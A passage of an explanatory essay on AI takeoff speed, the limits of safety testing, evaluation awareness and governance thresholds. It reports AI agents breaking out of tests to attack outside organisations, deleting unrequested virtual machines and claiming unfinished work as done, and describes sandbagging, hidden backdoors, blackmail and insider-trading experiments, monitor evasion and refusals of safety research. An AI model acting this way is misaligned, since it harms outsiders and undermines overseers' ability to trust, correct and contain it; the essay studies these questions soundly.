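However, years of past progress may be a poor unit for measuring jumps in such a fast-moving field. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, while GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 are 48 points apart. Six months of progress is about 7 points, the gap between o1 and GPT-5. An AI company could therefore gain an important lead in a single step that AI Impacts would consider tiny.

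Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about which measure to use. Christiano predicts that world output will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years. If he is right, people will see the economy speed up well before AI's effects become extreme. Yudkowsky answers that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, once people know what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 might earn a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 would transform society. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy, so output might not speed up until very late.

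### When improvements lead to further improvements

A gradual change can also have an abrupt effect because AI can help to build better AI. Suppose each improvement to AI makes k further improvements possible. As with the infections described earlier, one improvement from human researchers leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1−k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k reaches 1, the total has no limit.

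Suppose k rises by 0.1 a year, starting from 0.5. The total goes from 2 to 2.5, then 3.3, 5 and 10. In the fifth year it becomes unlimited, even though the AI itself made no jump that year.

AI Impacts notes that such a process might look like a discontinuity to people living through it but would not strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The project doubts that it will happen, because feedback loops are common and very few have grown fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. Christiano accepts that growth will run away but expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In the formula, k would pass through 0.3 and 0.6 on its way to 1. People would get some warning, but most of the visible acceleration would come near the end.

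In November 2026 METR published a report on how strong this loop is at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the investigation took 11 weeks. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which included scores for unreleased models, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

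According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

These numbers allow a crude estimate of k. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI has then multiplied the pace by about 1.67, and 1/(1−k) equals 1.67 when k is 0.4. If the pace has tripled and AI's share of the gain is the same, k is about 0.53. Both values are well below 1. But the formula assumes that every round of improvements has already had its full effect, and the newest models have had only weeks or months to contribute. The pace would also double at some point if k were on its way past 1. If k stays near 0.4, the pace should level off, so another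 year of measurements would be much more informative than this year's.

METR looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and was not confident in its final view, according to passages from the report that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

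What Anthropic's staff told METR may point to a bottleneck. Those who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. They may have exaggerated, or the model may speed up only some of the work. If 55% of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole would take about half as long. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the remaining 45% would limit the total speed-up to about 2.2 times.

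People disagree about acceleration partly because they can see different models. thezvi points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. Epoch's figures for public models now also suggest acceleration. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From then to Fable 5.2, it rose by about 25 points a year, or 1.8 times as fast. The second rate depends heavily on one recent score, and ending the comparison at Opus 5 in July would reduce it to about 18.

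METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, but research also involves deciding what is worth doing and judging whether it worked. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the institute. If such work stays difficult for AI, k could stay below 1 however good models become at code. If models slowly get better at it, the last few improvements could have a much larger effect than all the earlier ones.

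## What tests and incidents can establish about safety and danger

A trend in ability shows how much AI systems can do, but not whether they are safe. To judge safety, developers test their systems and watch what goes wrong once people use them. This evidence can prove very little about rare failures, as statisticians and engineers worked out long before modern AI.

### How many clean trials it takes

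Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation on 100 patients and none has died. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), if an event has happened to none of n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The surgeon's record is therefore compatible with a death rate of up to about 3%.

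The statistical rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, when n trials produce no failures. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To show with this confidence that an AI system fails in fewer than one in a million uses, testers need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

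Even one failure per million conversations may be too many. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day. This might be acceptable if a failure is a bad recipe, but not if it is useful advice on making a weapon.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers would have to wait over a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

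Butler and Finelli also examined a quicker method, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, six repairs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

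Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t+s). A program that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of working for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of working for another million.

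Anyone who claims much more than this must already have had strong reasons to trust the program, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that those reasons need a scientific foundation. The theory of materials provides one for makers of aircraft wings, but AI developers have nothing comparable. The limits of testing are well known in engineering. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but says such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

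AI developers can speed up testing by running thousands of copies of a model at once and faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this can help. In their example, a system that receives one input a month but takes a tenth of a second to test needs only 16 days of testing. A large AI company could therefore test a model on three million short conversations, but not on three million week-long research projects. Even for the conversations, someone would still have to judge whether each answer was a failure.

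A bigger problem is that the count restarts whenever the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. Retraining changes an AI model far more than a repair changes an ordinary program. A company that releases a new model every few months may never complete a long record for any model.

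### When real use is unlike the tests

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a share q of real situations are unlike anything in the tests, and the system might fail in all of them. The bound on its failure rate is then (1−q)(3/n) + q. If q is 0.001 and there have been three million clean trials, the bound is about one in a thousand, compared with one in a million under the rule of three alone. A billion more clean trials would hardly lower it, because nearly all of it comes from situations that the tests leave out.

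This bound is a worst case, because a system would rarely fail in every unfamiliar situation. If it failed in only 1% of them, the bound would be roughly one in 90,000. But testers would need evidence for the 1% figure, and by definition they have not tested the unfamiliar situations.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one setting from results in another. Such predictions are even harder for a general-purpose AI, because its users invent new tasks every day and some deliberately look for requests its developers did not expect. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about "before" and "after" concerns an extreme case of the same problem, because no safe test can give an AI a real opportunity to take over.

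Trials may also be less independent than they appear. If a company writes 300 scenarios and generates 10,000 variations of each, it has three million trials. But if a model that handles one variation nearly always handles the rest, those trials may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which gives a bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Developers can reduce q by adding real conversations to their tests and by monitoring the system after release. This works well for common failures that someone notices, less well for failures that are rare or hard to see, and not at all if the first serious failure is irreversible.

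### Lower and upper bounds on ability

Tests of ability have a different weakness. If a model completes a task, it clearly can do it. If it fails, testers know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts they gave it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

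In one set of computer security tests, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the flaws of a common type. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that surround a model. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5% result was therefore far below the limit of the model's ability.

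This still happens with newer models. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 was 37 percentage points higher with OpenAI's software around it than with the standard software. Trying to bring out everything a system can do is called elicitation, and even the choice of questions can affect the result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Its score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best questions for each model, instead of asking every model the same five as earlier researchers had, raised the score by up to 0.08.

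Barnett and Thiergart say that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks it. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a good team would find it 80% of the time if it were there. If one team finds nothing, the probability drops to about 17%. If three such teams search independently and find nothing, it drops below 1%. But three teams with the same poor tools would be little better than one, as the first result for GPT-4 Turbo shows.

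Barnett and Thiergart agree that the problem is less serious for misuse. To show that criminals cannot use a model for some attack, testers only need to be better than the criminals at getting it to do things, even if they don't know everything it can do. They may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but that advantage disappears if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it. Testers would also find it hard to match a government with large resources and secret expertise.

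For an AI that acts on its own, testers would have to be better at drawing out its abilities than the AI is at using them. The AI might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training the model on correct answers until it shows its full ability. That training requires people who know the correct answers, so it would not work for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

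Companies try to work around the missing upper bound by testing for simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks the simpler ability, they assume it is still some distance from the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may appear soon after the simpler one, before the next round of tests, or a single improvement may produce both at once. New scaffolding could suddenly produce both, because it can improve many abilities in a model that people are already using.

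### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, and researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

AI models can learn to recognise tests during training without being programmed to, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies scored higher than that company's older ones. The results also depended on which AI had taken part in the real conversations. All the models tended to rate transcripts from Claude as more natural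 than others, so a careless choice of transcripts could change the ranking.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models would recognise a test without a prompt, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that the questions were good enough and that the models answered honestly. Better questions raised their own scores by 0.08, which is a reason to be cautious about the first assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the second.

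Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

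The rule of three treats every trial as an independent sample of real behaviour. That assumption fails if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because its clean results on those tests all have the same cause. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests. Only the other 10% show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real, so three million clean trials count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate in real situations rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials show nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

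The tests that a model fails to recognise may be the least important ones. Souly and colleagues recreated ordinary coding tasks from their institute's own records so well that the best model could tell them from real use only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But every model they compared judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use. This may be partly unavoidable, because companies rarely give models such high-stakes work, and a model could reasonably treat it as a likely test. Souly and colleagues add that if models one day do this work for real, they may still treat it as a likely test, in which case the tests would still be informative.

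#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments suggest that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can find a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with recognising tests, then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed behaviour relevant to safety, including Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025). The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's experiments with Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

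Other results suggest that the effect is small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in different settings. It also cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are in a test. These results are reassuring about common failures but not about rare ones. A gap of half a percent would fall below the 1% threshold in the first comparison, but it is 5,000 times as large as one in a million.

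A model's answers are also a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in six open models that distinguished tests from ordinary prompts. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the signal's strength was a weak predictor of which answers would contain one. Counting remarks about tests would therefore miss most of whatever recognition there is.

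The signal may be less meaningful than it looks, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that methods of this kind mostly respond to the tidy format of standard test questions. This problem may affect the study by Heidari and colleagues, which took its test questions from standard collections and its ordinary prompts from real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

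OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it "metagaming". OpenAI says a model would need this reasoning to get around monitoring, though it does not consider the reasoning harmful in itself. It also says metagaming may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning as training continues. If so, a future model that never mentions tests could be failing to notice them, or it could have stopped writing this down. Its developers would need evidence other than its words to tell which.

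### Experiments that induce misbehaviour

Researchers have also looked for evidence of danger, often by creating misbehaviour themselves. In some experiments they train a model to have a known flaw and call it a model organism, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

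This showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden flaw, but not that ordinary training would create one, since the researchers had put it there. Model organisms are most useful for checking whether a detection method works, because researchers know what the method should find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* both use them to study models that recognise tests without mentioning it.

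In another kind of experiment, researchers put an ordinary model in an invented situation where misbehaving would help it reach a goal. One model ran a pretend investment fund, traded on an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. Another found out about an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. Researchers often call this scheming, meaning that an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

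#### The comparison with ape language

Twelve researchers at AISI criticised this work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as evidence that apes could form new phrases. But they were very attached to their animals, and nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

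Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive request for an orange, 16 signs long. Most of the funding for such research disappeared after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues make four similar criticisms of research on scheming:

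- It relies too much on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.
- Many studies have no proper control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may only show that models follow instructions.
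- There is no clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to let someone shut it down has to disobey one of the instructions. If the choice were between recommending two desserts, nobody would find its wavering sinister.
- Researchers describe the results in terms of what models want, understand or pretend, though a model can play many roles. An actor who plays a gangster on stage is not showing how he behaves at home.

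The critics say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. They add that the field is good at publishing its data and code, and that not every criticism applies to every study.

The blackmail experiment removed other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. It does set a lower bound on the danger, because it shows that the model can blackmail someone in at least one situation.

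The comparison with actors is less reassuring for AI agents, which can send emails, move money and run code. If a model playing a blackmailer sends a threat from a real email account, it makes no difference to the victim whether the model had a goal of its own. Knowing whether it had one would still help predict what it will do next, which is why Summerfield and colleagues ask for a theory. Their comparison with apes is also limited, because AI models keep gaining abilities, while the apes did not learn more language from one year to the next.

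The sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, from the same institute, used better methods. They varied one part of the scenario at a time, such as whether the research threatened to replace the model, to compare the results. An AI grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but when people read a sample of these, every one was a false alarm. Without that check, the study might have reported sabotage that had not happened.

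Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though two of the models often refused to help with safety research that they described as concerning. The researchers call the lack of sabotage initial evidence against one kind of risk. They note that their tests would miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not getting caught.

### The incidents of 2026

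The experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticised took place in invented settings. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on real systems, and nobody had designed a scenario to elicit this behaviour.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI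 found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

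Other incidents were smaller and happened in more ordinary work. Forkast, a news site, describes cases from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model deleted three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the user had not named, and it reported finishing work it had not done.

#### How each side reads them

People who fear a catastrophe can point out that nobody told the agents to attack outsiders, that hundreds of them cooperated, and that the victim noticed before the developer did. If companies cannot keep current agents inside a test, they may be even less able to contain more capable ones. The agents' apparent interest in the scoring does not reassure people with this fear, because an AI that does anything for a good score could be dangerous without hating anyone.

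People who expect AI to remain controllable can answer that the two largest cases came from hacking tests, where the agents' job was to break in. The barriers failed because people had built or configured them badly, and engineers know how to fix that. Nothing METR found suggests a long-term plan to take power. The agents were also easy enough to detect that outsiders noticed them. Barak expected visible failures of this kind to come before any disaster.

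Both readings fit the facts. The incidents would favor one more clearly if people knew how often agents stay within their limits. IIHS can compare cars because it divides deaths by years of driving, but nobody has published the total hours that AI agents have worked. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were in contact with each other, so their failures were not independent and may be statistically closer to one failure than to 700.

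Tests in simulations have a known number of trials. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports one such test by AISI, which used a pre-release version of Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

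This seems to contradict OpenAI's conclusion, from its own alignment tests, that Astra generally breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, because the tests covered different tasks and AISI had switched off some of the safeguards. A model might break small rules less often than its predecessor and still be more likely to carry out a serious attack when it gets the chance, and a single average would hide this difference.

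OpenAI also found that models like Astra could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, though mostly when researchers instructed them to. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the section on alignment, which now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Littlewood and Strigini said much the same about ordinary software in 1993, when software recognising a test was not yet a concern.

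### What "neither" covers

The argument from missing precedent holds that experience can show neither the safety nor the danger of AGI. Whether that is true depends on how much danger people have in mind. One well-documented case is enough to show that AI agents can harm outsiders when nobody has asked them to, and there were several in 2026. These agents were not AGI by most definitions, but their behavior is some evidence that a more capable system of a similar kind could do the same.

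Testers can also demonstrate a limited kind of safety that is good enough for many uses. With 300 independent trials and no failures, they can show that a system fails at a particular kind of task less than 1% of the time, as long as real use resembles the trials and the system behaves the same way in both.

The incidents are evidence for the early steps on a path to catastrophe, in which an AI does something hazardous and the effects reach the outside world. They do not show that the damage would spread widely or that attempts to stop it would fail. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was still able to act against its agents, but that does not show that people could stop a much more capable system. To demonstrate that AGI will not cause a catastrophe, testers would have to rule out failures too rare to wait for, in situations they could not safely create. Limited harm has already happened,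 but the evidence still establishes neither that AGI would cause a catastrophe nor that it would not.

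## How developers and governments decide without proof or a clear line

Companies release new AI models every few months, so neither they nor governments can wait for proof that a model is safe or dangerous. Companies list abilities that would be dangerous and add safeguards when a model might have one. They have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lawmakers choose a measurable quantity and regulate models that exceed a set level. In each case someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and people disagree about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe or others should have to show that it is dangerous.

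### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In 2023, METR proposed that companies adopt written policies for dangerous AI abilities, and one company piloted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Typically, a company names abilities that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for them and commits to stronger safeguards at each higher level of ability.

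OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to use, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

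OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. "Many" and "well-protected" are vague, so even perfect tests would leave borderline cases. But OpenAI can apply the definition without deciding whether the model is an AGI, which makes sense for systems with uneven abilities.

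On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI said it required its strictest safeguards because Astra models "may have" these capabilities. Many training and testing jobs were still on hold.

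By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, and it published its reasons in *Path to Astra*. The model got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

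These results are strong evidence that Astra has the ability. No number of failed attacks in August could have proved that the ability was absent. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the stricter rules would have come 25 days later, even though the model was already just as capable.

Crossing the threshold did not stop the release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The company limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs try to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone tried five independent tricks of average difficulty, there would be about a 36% chance that at least one would work. OpenAI also uses software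 that detects misuse and restricts accounts it considers risky, so a trick that gets past the model may still fail. But the framework does not define "sufficiently minimize" with a number, so deciding whether to release or wait is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could help expert teams create new weapons that might cause far more harm than COVID-19.

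In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 under an earlier version of the first threshold. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the second threshold, CB-2. This judgement is harder to support than the one in 2025, because it is a claim that the model lacks an ability. Having two thresholds lets the company treat common and rare dangers differently, but it also has to decide how far the help it has observed would extend to weapons that nobody has made.

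### What "cannot rule out" does

A company could require proof of danger before it adds safeguards, or proof of safety before it leaves them out. The two rules lead to different decisions only when a model's test results are inconclusive. A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous is following the second rule.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 have a dangerous ability. Tests prove that 12 of those 20 have it and that 50 of the 80 harmless models don't, which leaves 8 dangerous and 30 harmless models unresolved. If the company requires proof of danger before adding safeguards, it releases the 8 dangerous models without extra protection. If it requires proof of safety before leaving them out, it puts unnecessary safeguards on the 30 harmless ones. Requiring proof of safety is the better rule if missing one dangerous model is more than 3.75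 times as bad as protecting one harmless model, which is almost certainly true when the danger is a serious attack on hospitals or power grids.

The rule works less well as models improve. Earlier models failed simple tests, which showed that they were far from the threshold. The leading models pass those tests, so testers will be able to clear fewer of them. Eventually every new model will get the strictest safeguards. This may be the right policy, but the threshold will then no longer distinguish between models, and companies will need a higher one.

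A company also decides for itself what it has ruled out, and it loses money if it is cautious while its competitors are not. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The British government has so far taken a softer approach. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, but said the institute was not seeking to impose requirements.

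### A line drawn in law

The European Union's AI Act draws a line at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", and so counts it as having "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

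A common approximation for training computation is 6ND operations, where N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it is trained on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's figure. A model with a tenth as many parameters, trained on the same text, would be well below it.

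Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. The figure is also hard to dispute, since it depends on the hardware and time the developer has paid for. More computation has also generally made models more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as a first filter to find models that deserve closer attention, but not to decide which safeguards those models need.

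Training computation is an incomplete measure of a model's abilities. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations could be matched 32 months later by one trained with 10²⁴, which would fall below the threshold. Training computation also excludes the computation that reasoning models use when they answer, and the software around a model, which made a large difference to Astra's scores. Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work.

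A narrow model can be dangerous with much less computation than a general one. In 2023 President Biden signed an order that required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also uses 10²⁶ for general models. A model may therefore fall under European law but not Californian law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under either law.

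The figure of 10²⁵ is as arbitrary as a speed limit, but a speed limit saves police and drivers from arguing about what speed is dangerous on each road. A line through a continuum is useful if it is easy to check, if most of the serious cases are on one side, and if mistakes near it do little harm.

The AI Act limits the harm from mistakes by treating the line as a presumption. The developer of a model above the line can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it or move the line. The line seems reasonable as a filter for deciding who has to provide more evidence, but it would be a poor way to decide which models are safe.

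In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI proposed a series of thresholds based mainly on perplexity, together with other tests. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between ten equally likely options. Unlike computation, perplexity measures the result of training, so it would reflect improvements from more efficient training methods.

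InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. They are hard to compare partly because companies split text differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, though both were equally good at predicting the word. Researchers can correct for this by measuring per letter, but they would also need to agree on which text to use. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

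OpenAI suggests that the test for passing the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how reliably people or programs can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is closer to an empirical safety criterion than perplexity is, because testers can plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. The test would still depend on whether planted misbehaviour resembles real misbehaviour.

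### What a safety case contains

British regulators have used safety cases since 1965, when they introduced them for nuclear power. A safety case states what the system is, where people will use it and what could go wrong. It then makes claims about why each danger is acceptably small, gives evidence for each claim, and explains why the evidence supports it.

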